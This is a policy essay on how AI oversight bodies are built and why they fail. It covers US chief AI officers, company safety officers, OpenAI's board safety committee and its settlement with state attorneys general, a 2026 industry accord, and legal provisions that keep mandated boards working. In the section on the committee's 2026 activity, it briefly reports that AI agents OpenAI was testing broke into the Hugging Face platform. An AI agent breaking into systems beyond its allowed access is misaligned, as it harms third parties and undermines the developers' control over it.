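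President Trump revoked Biden's order, but a new OMB memorandum in April 2025 kept the governance boards and the chief AI officers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that the lists of AI uses also remained in place. According to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, the memorandum required OMB's director to set up a council of the officers within 90 days. The council will expire after five years unless the director extends it.

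Nobody appears to have published a turnover rate for the officers in 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is a search by FedScoop, a news site on government technology, which identified 17 officers after the change of administration. Five were also chief information officers, five held senior data posts and three were chief technology officers. The departments of Homeland Security, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, and the Social Security Administration, did not respond to repeated requests to name theirs. All four had publicly named an officer in October 2024. They may still have had one and not replied to the journalist, but for outsiders, a post with no publicly named holder lacks the first of the five features.

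Turnover and second jobs also affected the leadership of the CAIO Council. The council's *Leadership & Members* page says the federal chief AI officer chairs it and lists Gregory Barbaccia, who is also the government's chief information officer, as its leader. GovCIO Media's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reported that he was due to leave OMB at the end of August 2026. The same article cites a survey in which 30% of responding chief data officers also served as chief AI officer in 2025. Only 12% of the 189 officials who received the survey answered, so that share represents about seven people at most.

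The officers' duties are a bigger problem than their second jobs. OMB's guidance makes them responsible for promoting AI as well as managing its risks, and both memoranda let them waive required safeguards for a particular system. They are therefore partly responsible for the risks they are supposed to check. The balance has also shifted toward promotion. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes a Trump administration focused on speeding up the use of AI, and warns that results may be uneven across agencies. An officer whose superiors judge her by how quickly the agency adopts AI has a reason to grant waivers.

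### Where private firms must name someone

China comes closest to requiring a safety officer at private AI firms. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, make providers responsible for the safety of their algorithms. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register those algorithms with the internet regulator, and the registration form has a field for the person responsible for algorithm safety. Generative AI services of the same kind must register too.

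This gives the regulator a person to contact and to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The algorithm rules don't protect that person from dismissal or guarantee a budget or access to the board. China's 2025 regulation on network data goes further for firms that handle data the state considers important. Their data security officer must have relevant expertise, must be a member of management, and has the right to report directly to the authorities. That right is unusual and could matter a great deal when the officer and the firm disagree.

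In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill on AI in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025. It would have ministers require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have a designated AI officer, who would ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias. Parliament has not passed it. The bill's main weakness is that it covers too many businesses. A café that takes bookings through a chatbot would need an officer, as would a frontier developer. The duty to "ensure" safe use also suits a manager who controls the product better than it suits an adviser.

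The main frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU do not require developers to appoint a safety officer of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering their internal governance, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act requires general-purpose model developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but that representative is a legal contact. Under the same Act, firms that use high-risk systems will have to assign trained people with enough authority to oversee them, though each person oversees a particular system and does not review the firm's decisions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to this role, because firms that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for the most serious risks and give the people responsible adequate resources.

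SB 53 provides one of the five features, though it does not create the post. It bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A firm without a safety officer may therefore still have several employees with some of the protection an officer would need.

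Some developers have created such a post voluntarily. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the 2024 version of that policy, the officer and the chief executive together approved decisions on training and releasing models, which gave the officer far more power than a data protection officer has. But in October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He knew the models well, but he was reviewing work he helped to lead. Because the post is voluntary, Anthropic can also change the officer's powers or abolish the post.

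Rumman Chowdhury ran a voluntary AI ethics team at Twitter, which the company dissolved after Elon Musk bought it. According to Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, she later led the US Defense Department's responsible AI division and left when the Trump administration reorganised it. She concludes that such teams will last only if the law requires them. Her two cases can't establish how often teams are closed or reorganised, and the European survey shows that even an officer required by law can have little time and no budget. Still, a new owner of a European firm that must have a data protection officer cannot simply abolish the post.

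### When the chief executive overrules the officer

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Friday. Its safety officer says the testers need two more weeks to find out how much the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The head of product disagrees, and the chief executive decides to release the model on Friday as planned.

| Feature | Effect on Friday's release | Effect afterwards |
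|---|---|---|
| Named person | None | Investigators know whom to ask |
| Expertise | Makes the objection more convincing | Fewer false alarms, so managers may listen next time |
| Access to the top | Could stop the release if the board hears the objection in time | Directors cannot say that nobody told them |
| Protection from dismissal | None | The officer is still in post for the next release |
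| Time and budget | Too late to help | Testing can start earlier next time |

Only access to the top is likely to change Friday's result, and only if the officer can reach someone above the person who overruled them. A right to report to "the highest management level" may be worthless here, since the chief executive has already heard and rejected the objection. The officer needs a right to go to the board within days. European data protection officers most commonly report once or twice a year, which would be far too late.

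Protection from dismissal matters more before a dispute than during one, because an officer who expects to lose her job may never raise an objection that someone would have to overrule. Dismissal records don't show objections that were never raised, which is another reason the low European figure is not very reassuring.

The officer's place in the organisation affects how early she learns of a problem. Chowdhury's Twitter team was an engineering unit inside the core product group, and she prefers that to a separate policy or research arm, whose members "have to be invited to the product table". An officer in the product group might have asked for the two extra weeks a month earlier, when they would have cost the firm much less. But she would also work more closely with the people she reviews, and might work for them, which could make her less independent. A direct line to the board reduces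 that risk but doesn't remove it.

None of the five features gives the officer power to delay the release. A legislator would have to add that power, most obviously as a full veto. But an officer with a veto shares responsibility for every model she lets through, so she has a reason to defend those decisions later instead of looking for faults in them. Firms would also have a stronger motive to choose someone agreeable. A short hold that the board can lift by a recorded vote would avoid most of these problems, because the final decision would still belong to the firm. But a mistaken officer could hold up a harmless product, possibly while a competitor released a riskier one.

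Another option is to require firms to tell the regulator whenever they overrule their safety officer on a serious risk. A firm could still release the model, but the regulator would know which releases to examine first. Managers might respond by telling the officer less, so the requirement would work only if the officer also had a right to see test results and release plans. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to read the reports.

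The easiest safeguard to add is a rule that whoever overrules the officer must write down the reasons. The chief executive would then have to explain why two more weeks of testing were unnecessary, in a document that directors, regulators or a court could later read, though this would probably not stop the release on Friday. Few organisations reliably record their reasons without a clear rule. In the median country of the European survey, only 35% of respondents said that they always documented their reasons for rejecting the data protection officer's advice.

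## Safety committees inside AI companies

A safety officer needs someone to appeal to if the chief executive overrules them. At OpenAI, that would be the Safety and Security Committee, a group of board directors who review how the company develops and releases its models. In September 2026, five other large technology companies promised to give a board committee a similar job.

Committees with similar names can have very different powers. One may only give advice, which managers can ignore. Another may be able to delay a release until the company has dealt with a concern, and a third may be able to block it for good. Membership also matters, because executives who sit on a committee end up reviewing their own decisions. A committee that sees only what management prepares for it will rarely find a problem that management has missed or would like to hide. Members answer to whoever can replace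 them, usually the rest of the board.

A company can drop a voluntary committee much more easily than one required by law or by a settlement with a public authority. The main AI laws don't appear to require developers to have a safety committee, so the evidence on legally required committees comes from ordinary workplaces.

### Oregon's workplace committees

In 1991 Oregon began requiring employers to set up health and safety committees, generally at firms with eleven or more employees. Under Oregon Revised Statutes' *Rules for ORS 654.176; contents* (2015), half of the members represent the employer and half are employees who volunteer or are elected by their colleagues. The state sets how often committees meet. Employers must pay employee members for their time and keep written records of every meeting, which the state can inspect. The committees can only advise, since Oregon OSHA's *Summary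 and Explanation of the Final Standard* (2008) describes their purpose as making recommendations together with management.

Weil (1999), in *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes*, compared safety inspection records from the two years before and the two years after committees became mandatory. Unions were already known to strengthen the enforcement of safety law. If committees could do the same, enforcement at non-union workplaces should have started to catch up with enforcement at unionized ones.

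Instead, the gap widened, as enforcement became considerably stronger in union workplaces but only slightly stronger in non-union ones. Weil concluded that the committees supplemented unions rather than replacing them. This is probably because committee members with a union behind them are less afraid to call inspectors about a hazard their manager won't fix, though the inspection records can't confirm this. Weil's comparison also covers only one state, so anything else that changed in 1991 and mattered more to union workplaces would look like an effect of the committees.

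Pennsylvania gives employers a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified joint safety committee. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Hangsheng Liu and colleagues, 2010) found that injury rates at participating firms fell no faster than at comparable firms outside the scheme. Firms that trained their committee members, as the scheme required, did reduce injuries, but so many others ignored this and other requirements that the scheme had no detectable effect overall. The training may not explain the whole reduction, because well-run firms may be more likely both to train people and to prevent accidents.

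*Joint Committees*, an essay subtitled "No Substitute for Union Action", supports laws that require committees but argues that committees can't solve serious safety problems by themselves. The essay clearly favours unions, but Weil's results are consistent with this argument. Committees in Oregon's unionised firms varied a lot in what they did, so a union doesn't guarantee an active committee either. The best evidence is for training and support from somebody outside management. Paid time and written records probably help too, though neither study isolates their effect.

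### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI announced its safety committee in May 2024. Three directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and Sam Altman, the chief executive, led the committee, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was helping to lead a review of the company he ran. Data Phoenix reported that Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, criticized the committee as a familiar type of self-regulation that does "virtually nothing in the way of actual oversight".

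The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, then made recommendations, including one about its own independence. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman and Taylor were no longer listed as members. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined D'Angelo and Seligman. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety evaluations of one model, o1.

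All of this was still the company's choice, and the board could have reversed it. The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, which the company wanted to turn into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds assets, supervise charities and could have objected.

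OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control and made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware made these commitments a condition of its formal statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California put them in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it "a substantial improvement" on that plan.

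### Who may sit on it, and what it may stop and see

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the board of the business. Kolter was the first chair under the agreement. The memorandum does not apply this rule to the other members, so it would allow the board to put Altman back on the committee, though not as chair. Members who sit on both boards help run the business they are checking, although on questions of safety and security they may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one director besides the chair served only on the nonprofit's board, but that director does not have to join the committee.

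On paper, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This matters because managers help write those thresholds. The nonprofit and the business must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.

An approval right is stronger than a veto because a release cannot go ahead until the committee agrees, whereas under a veto it goes ahead unless the committee objects in time. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", but the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes a looser arrangement. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees management's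 decisions. The contract should show which description is right. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a model's training. The strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. But the committee's job also covers development, and a dangerous training run is presumably an action that relates to safety. OpenAI should clarify this, since an AI system can do damage before it is released.

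The chair may attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees, and receives whatever that board receives. But if managers don't tell the board about a bad test result, he won't learn of it this way. The memorandum gives the other members no equivalent right, and it doesn't let any of them demand records directly from engineers. In 2024 OpenAI promised that management would brief the committee on the evaluations of major models and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. That contact may be the committee's best chance of hearing something management would have left out.

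The memorandum does not mention a budget or staff for the committee, but the committee could get both indirectly through the nonprofit. The nonprofit can use the business's employees, models and research free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and its board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. The committee could therefore ask that board for five engineers to repeat a test, though they would still be employed by the business and would return to their usual managers afterwards.

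### Who enforces the undertakings

Disputes over California's memorandum with OpenAI go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it ends only if both sides consent in writing. This makes the committee much harder to abolish than it was in 2024. OpenAI must also tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. But the memorandum sets no notice period for such a change, though it requires 21 days' notice for a change of control over the business. It also doesn't say that the attorney general may refuse a change to the committee's authority.

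A court could easily deal with some breaches, such as moving the committee into the business or appointing a chair from the wrong board. Inactivity would be much harder to prove, because the memorandum sets no minimum number of meetings and requires no minutes. The committee could meet once a year without clearly breaching it. Rajasthan's employment council, by contrast, broke a written rule when it stopped meeting.

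The attorney general can also question senior people from the business, who must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, who must be available twice a year. The memorandum doesn't schedule any meetings with the safety committee, although its members would know best whether management was listening to them. Adding them to one of the existing meetings would take almost no extra effort.

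### What the committee did in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the committee's meetings, its budget or its staff size. Outsiders therefore depend on what the company mentions in passing, and it had several occasions to mention the committee in 2026.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI spokesperson promised a thorough review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). SecurityBrief US reported that the company was tightening its controls, even where this slowed research, and regularly briefing the committee on the effects. Both accounts come from the company, and neither describes anything the committee decided.

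The next month OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the decision at length and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, but it does not mention the committee. The committee may have ordered the pause, approved a plan from management, or only heard about it afterwards.

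On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra, the model behind much of this concern, as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Later that month it decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Again, there seems to be no public record of what the committee did. If it forced managers to shelve a model they wanted to sell, that would be the best evidence so far that a company committee can work. If managers decided alone, that would be evidence of their caution but would show little about the committee.

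The committee also depends on the people who test the models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The new arrangement may work just as well, but a committee without its own staff would have difficulty checking.

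OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish when each committee met, who attended, which models it discussed and whether it asked for changes. American universities already publish the minutes of committees that review risky biological experiments.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, officially titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the 308-word text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

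The first layer is internal controls. Companies must monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, especially on cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must make sure that models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. The last layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors", which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

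The design is sensible because the committee hears from both the internal team and the auditor. If the team reports that the monitoring works but the auditor reports that it misses half the attacks, the directors know they need to investigate. OpenAI's committee has no such second source under its settlement.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary. Its passages on the committee don't define "independent". At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so even a director with no other tie to the company owes the seat to him. The text also doesn't set the number of members, require any of them to understand AI, or specify how often the committee meets or who pays for its work. Nobody has to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no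 common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the Accord doesn't give it the power to halt a release. The Accord is weaker than OpenAI's settlement on this point, and both are weaker than Oregon's rules for ordinary employers on records and paid time.

| | Oregon workplace committee | OpenAI's committee under the California memorandum | Board committee under the Accord |
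|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Half employees, half employer's representatives | Chair may not sit on the business's board; no such rule for others | "Independent", not defined |
| Strongest stated power | Recommend changes | Halt a release | Ensure that the company fixes problems |
| Meetings | The state sets the frequency | No minimum | No minimum |
| Money or time | Paid time for employee members | No budget, but the nonprofit can call on the business's staff | Not mentioned |
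| Records | Written, open to state inspectors | None required | None required |
| Enforcement | State regulator | Attorneys general | None in the text |

The companies' first responses varied, according to an October Associated Press report carried by KSL. It found that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta pointed to changes in how its board works, and Google to an earlier statement by its chief executive. Nvidia and xAI did not reply. The White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies.

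### Supporters and critics of the Accord

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the Accord for its flexibility, since companies can change their controls as models change and can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also argues that audits may reveal a weak process before it causes harm. Because the promises are public, the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks them. But Cato complains that the Accord's text leaves companies unsure when and how the government could intervene.

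The FTC argument is promising but probably covers only the clearest failures. A company that never hired an auditor would have broken its promise, but one whose board committee met once a year for 20 minutes could say it had kept its word, because it promised no more than that in the Accord. The FTC's chairman also helps to lead the president's AI task force, so the FTC seems unlikely to bring a case against a company the White House wants to protect.

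Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who now helps to run the AI Now Institute, told the Associated Press that self-regulation had consistently failed. She compared the Accord unfavourably with the voluntary commitments that AI companies made under President Biden, which included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that companies could put pressure on their internal teams and hired evaluators, and questioned whether companies should make decisions with such broad effects on society at all.

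David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. If a company finished a new model every six weeks, a board committee that met quarterly would have about two new models to consider between meetings. The committee would have to hold extra meetings, or let somebody else decide and check the decision later.

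The signatories did not rule out legislation. The Accord itself allows that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time.

### Whether a company can check itself

The case for company committees rests on access, expertise and speed. Directors can learn about a model while engineers are still training it, months before most regulators would hear of it, and can ask the people who built it to explain it. If they have the power to stop a release, they can do so the same day, whereas a public authority usually has to gather evidence and give the company a chance to respond first.

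Some emergencies require action before a board committee could meet. OpenAI, for example, now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. A committee can approve this rule in advance and then check whether staff followed it.

The argument against these committees is that their members answer to the people they are supposed to check, or to people who want the same things. The board usually picks the committee, and directors who keep delaying profitable models may not keep their seats for long. Management also prepares most of what committee members read.

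Supporters can point out that directors have legal duties and reputations to protect. OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, also have a duty to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety. But a duty deters people only if someone can find out that they have breached it. Because no minutes are published, the attorneys general are almost the only outsiders who could discover a breach.

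Employees are another possible check, since they see the test results first. They hold half the committee seats in Oregon, but board committees reserve none for them, and speaking to outsiders is risky. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to KSL. OpenAI replied that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make colleagues more careful about what they share, and perhaps about what they tell a director.

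Outside audits can test whether a committee works, which is the best reply to the critics. An auditor could pick 20 safety concerns at random from all those that engineers recorded in a year and trace what happened to each. If the committee heard about 18 of them and can show what it did, that is good evidence that it is working. If it heard about three, most concerns are being filtered out before they reach the directors, who may not know this is happening. The auditor would need the engineers' own records, because management's summary would already have been filtered.

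A company that is free to choose its own auditor can find one who asks easy questions, though Cato sees that freedom as an advantage. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" It is a fair question, although she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI audits.

State law is beginning to address parts of this. Illinois will require AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. California's registry of AI auditors is a lighter measure that could help outsiders check who is offering audits. Neither measure is enough to make auditors independent if the company still picks them, pays them and can replace them after a critical report. A rule that sends the full report to a regulator at the same time as the board committee would help, because the company could no longer suppress the findings, even though it could still dismiss the auditor.

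## Whether lessons from other boards apply to AI, and which legal provisions help

Much of the evidence on mandated bodies comes from boards that have nothing to do with AI. Applying it to AI takes an argument by comparison:

1. Governments have formed many mandated boards late, and many boards have met rarely or lacked money.
2. The causes lie in how legislators wrote the mandates and in what politicians gain from a weak board.
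3. AI mandates share those features.
4. AI bodies will therefore tend to fail in the same ways, unless their laws are different.

The conclusion describes a tendency, so a few well-run AI bodies would not refute it. But the argument works only if it is true of boards in general, and the best-known cases are a poor sample of them.

### How common failure is

Auditors, courts and journalists look for trouble, so the boards they examine are more likely to be failing than boards in general. Suppose a country has 100 mandated boards, 20 of which barely function. If auditors respond to complaints, they might examine 15 of those 20 and only five of the 80 that work. Three quarters of the audited boards would then be failing, although the true rate is one in five. India's employment councils and construction funds became known through audits and a lawsuit, so they are good evidence of how boards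 fail but weak evidence of how often they do.

A full count avoids this problem. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) comes close to one, following US federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997. By the end of the period, 62% of them no longer existed, and changes in political control were one of the main causes. But an agency can close because it has finished its work, and one that survives may still do nothing. Anne Joseph O'Connell's *Vacant Offices* (2009) comes closer to measuring empty seats. It found that from 1977 to 2005, senior posts requiring Senate confirmation had no confirmed holder for 15% to 25% of the time on average.

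No study appears to have counted how many of a country's mandated boards started late, missed meetings or had no budget. Researchers could do this for one large group, US federal advisory committees, using the government's public database, which records their meetings and costs.

Full counts exist for some AI mandates, and compliance rates vary widely. By June 2026, a third of EU states had designated both kinds of AI authority, while all had listed their fundamental rights bodies. By October 2024, every major US agency had publicly named a chief AI officer, but most other agencies had not. Rates were low among small agencies and for duties that needed a new national law. It is therefore fair to say that many boards fail, but not that most do. Compliance depends too much on the kind of duty for a single failure rate to be useful.

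### Poor drafting or deliberate neglect

Terry Moe, another political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that weak agencies often result from deliberate political choices. A law usually needs some votes from its opponents, who in return ask for features that make the agency slow or easy to challenge. Supporters worry about losing the next election, so they write detailed rules for the agency that a hostile successor can't easily change, but those rules also hinder its work.

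One of Moe's examples is the 1970 US workplace safety law, which gave standards and inspections to an agency in the Labor Department, appeals to a separate commission, and research to an institute in another department. This arrangement makes sense as a settlement between unions and employers, though someone designing a system simply to work well would probably not have chosen it.

Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) finds that Congress has been more likely to protect a new agency from presidential control when the president's opponents control Congress. That will be the case in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress under a Republican president. But in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court removed the main protection, limits on dismissing members, from boards with real power over firms.

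The text of a law may not show whether a provision is weak by mistake or by design. One way to tell is to see what legislators do after someone points out the defect. It was probably a mistake if they fix it quickly, but it probably suits somebody if they leave it for ten years.

Another way is to compare governments bound by the same legal text. Denmark and Austria had the same duty under the AI Act, but only Denmark met the deadline, so the Act's wording cannot explain the difference. The wording may explain why Austria faced so few consequences for being late.

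Even a well-drafted law can't protect a board from a government that wants it empty. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, have staggered six-year terms in statute. President Trump fired all of them in 2026, PYMNTS reported. The National AI Advisory Committee kept its legal existence but had held no public meeting since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. (Its January 2025 vote on a draft report was an exception.)

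The evidence supports both causes, and politics looks like the bigger one. This limits what better drafting can achieve, since a clause helps only if it makes neglect harder or more visible, or if somebody faces worse consequences for it.

### How AI differs from older subjects of regulation

A handful of developers build the most advanced models, whereas a labour board deals with a whole country's employers. A small AI board can therefore get to know every firm it oversees, which makes a modest budget less damaging. But a few rich companies can organise against a board much more easily than thousands of small employers can.

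An idle board does more harm in AI because the technology develops quickly. A warning about an AI model may be useless once newer models have replaced it, whereas an appeal against a dismissal is still worth deciding after three years. A developer that released a model every six weeks would release about 45 of them during a gap as long as the Merit Systems Protection Board's from 2017 to 2022.

AI boards also have a harder time getting access to what they oversee. A factory inspector can walk in and look at a machine, but an outsider can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and its allies wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They were arguing for mandatory audits, but the point is hard to dispute.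 An AI board without a legal right of access could be formed and fully staffed and still have nothing to examine.

The shortage of AI experts makes late appointments to AI oversight bodies more likely. India's councils needed people who understood rural work, and the country has millions of them. An AI panel competes with regulators' evaluation teams and developers for the same small group of specialists.

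Public attention is the only difference that clearly favours AI bodies. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). New advocacy groups are pressing Congress on AI, and a government that left a prominent AI board empty would face public criticism.

Attention tends to fade, though, and boards need appointments long after the law has passed. It also goes more to new initiatives, such as the White House task force, than to existing bodies. So far it has produced many bills, but as of early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

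Apart from public attention, little about AI suggests that its boards will be run better than older ones. The problems of older boards are a reason for caution, but they are not enough to predict how AI boards will perform, because nobody knows how often boards fail in general and public attention to AI might last longer than usual.

### Provisions that could prevent failure

Seven legal provisions address the failures of older boards. The evidence for each comes from one or a few laws, so it can show that a provision has worked or failed somewhere, but not how often.

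#### A default authority

A default clause names a body that takes over if the government has not chosen one by the deadline. Under the US Affordable Care Act of 2010, each state could run its own marketplace for health insurance, and the federal health department had to run one in any state that did not. By 2015, 34 states were relying on the federal marketplace, as the Supreme Court noted in *King v. Burwell*. Without the default clause, their residents would have had no marketplace.

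The AI Act could have assigned market surveillance to each country's data protection authority by default if the government had not named an authority by August 2025. Every country would then have had a market surveillance authority, though the data protection authority might have been a poor choice for machinery or medical devices.

The drawback is that a default makes it easy to do nothing, and the body that takes over may be unprepared. For example, the federal health insurance website failed badly when it opened in October 2013.

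A deadline is much weaker without a default. A Senate bill for a commission on AI and the economy would require all members to be selected within 45 days of enactment, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. The bill has a different safeguard. Four congressional leaders from both parties would choose the first ten members, so one leader who refused to act could leave at most three of those seats empty.

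#### Holdover terms

Members of the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, may stay on after their terms end for as long as it takes to replace them. Ellen Weintraub's term ended in April 2007, and she served until President Trump removed her in February 2025.

The holdover rule kept the commission working for years, but it also let presidents and senators put off appointments. When one member resigned in 2019, the commission lost its quorum of four, and all three remaining members were serving on expired terms. Limiting holdovers to a year or two would keep some of the pressure on whoever makes the appointments.

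#### A funding floor

A funding floor, which is a legal minimum for a body's budget, works best when it rises with the body's workload. New York City voters approved one in 2019 for the Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the police. The city must fund a board staff equal to at least 0.65% of the number of uniformed officers, or 221 staff for 34,000 officers.

The mayor can go below the floor by declaring in writing that the city's finances require it. In January 2024 the board stopped investigating some less serious complaints and blamed a lack of resources, so even a floor tied to workload can be too low or too easy to avoid. Budget officials may also treat the minimum as the right amount and provide no more.

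Congress often authorises funding, which is weaker than setting a funding floor because it only permits later spending. A House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the US AI centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's present budget, but Congress would still have to vote the money each year. A federal floor would need fees or automatic funding.

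#### Duties that start only once the body exists

Legislators can make part of a law wait until the oversight body is ready. Whether this speeds up the body's formation depends on which part waits. If developers must wait for permission to do something, they lose from every month of delay and will press for appointments. If their duties wait instead, both they and any politician who opposes the rules gain from the delay.

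The US law on natural gas does the latter. A company can't build an interstate pipeline without approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When FERC lost its quorum in February 2017, pipeline companies complained loudly, and it had a quorum again that August. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which mainly hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, lost its quorum in January 2017 and didn't regain it until 2022.

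Industry pressure does not always get a board's seats filled. The US Export-Import Bank needs a quorum to approve its larger loans, and big exporters wanted those loans. Senators who opposed the bank's existence still kept it without a quorum from July 2015 to May 2019. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that seats are more likely to be filled when vacancies hurt a powerful group, unless determined opponents control the appointments.

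Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the strongest version for AI. Their bill would pause development of the most powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is "fully staffed" and has written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Developers would then have a strong reason to want the department set up, but also to want friendly people running it. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving a few posts unfilled.

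#### Published minutes and vacancies

Publication works by letting outsiders learn of a failure while they can still act on it. California's Maddy Act requires local governments to publish a yearly list of the board seats that will fall vacant, and to post a notice when a member leaves early. Published minutes show whether the remaining members meet.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the Act fills seats faster, so the case for it rests mostly on what happens without it. A public list of missed meetings would have shown within months that Rajasthan's employment council was inactive, long before the auditors did.

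The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced AI models, applies the idea to the firms and their auditors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, the bill would create a public registry of large developers and have GAO report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of them. Publication costs little, and although boards would have to keep some security findings secret, they could safely publish a list of their empty seats.

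#### A right to sue over inaction

The US Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order agency action that officials have "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires. A court could order a department to publish a rule by a certain date, but not to oversee AI properly.

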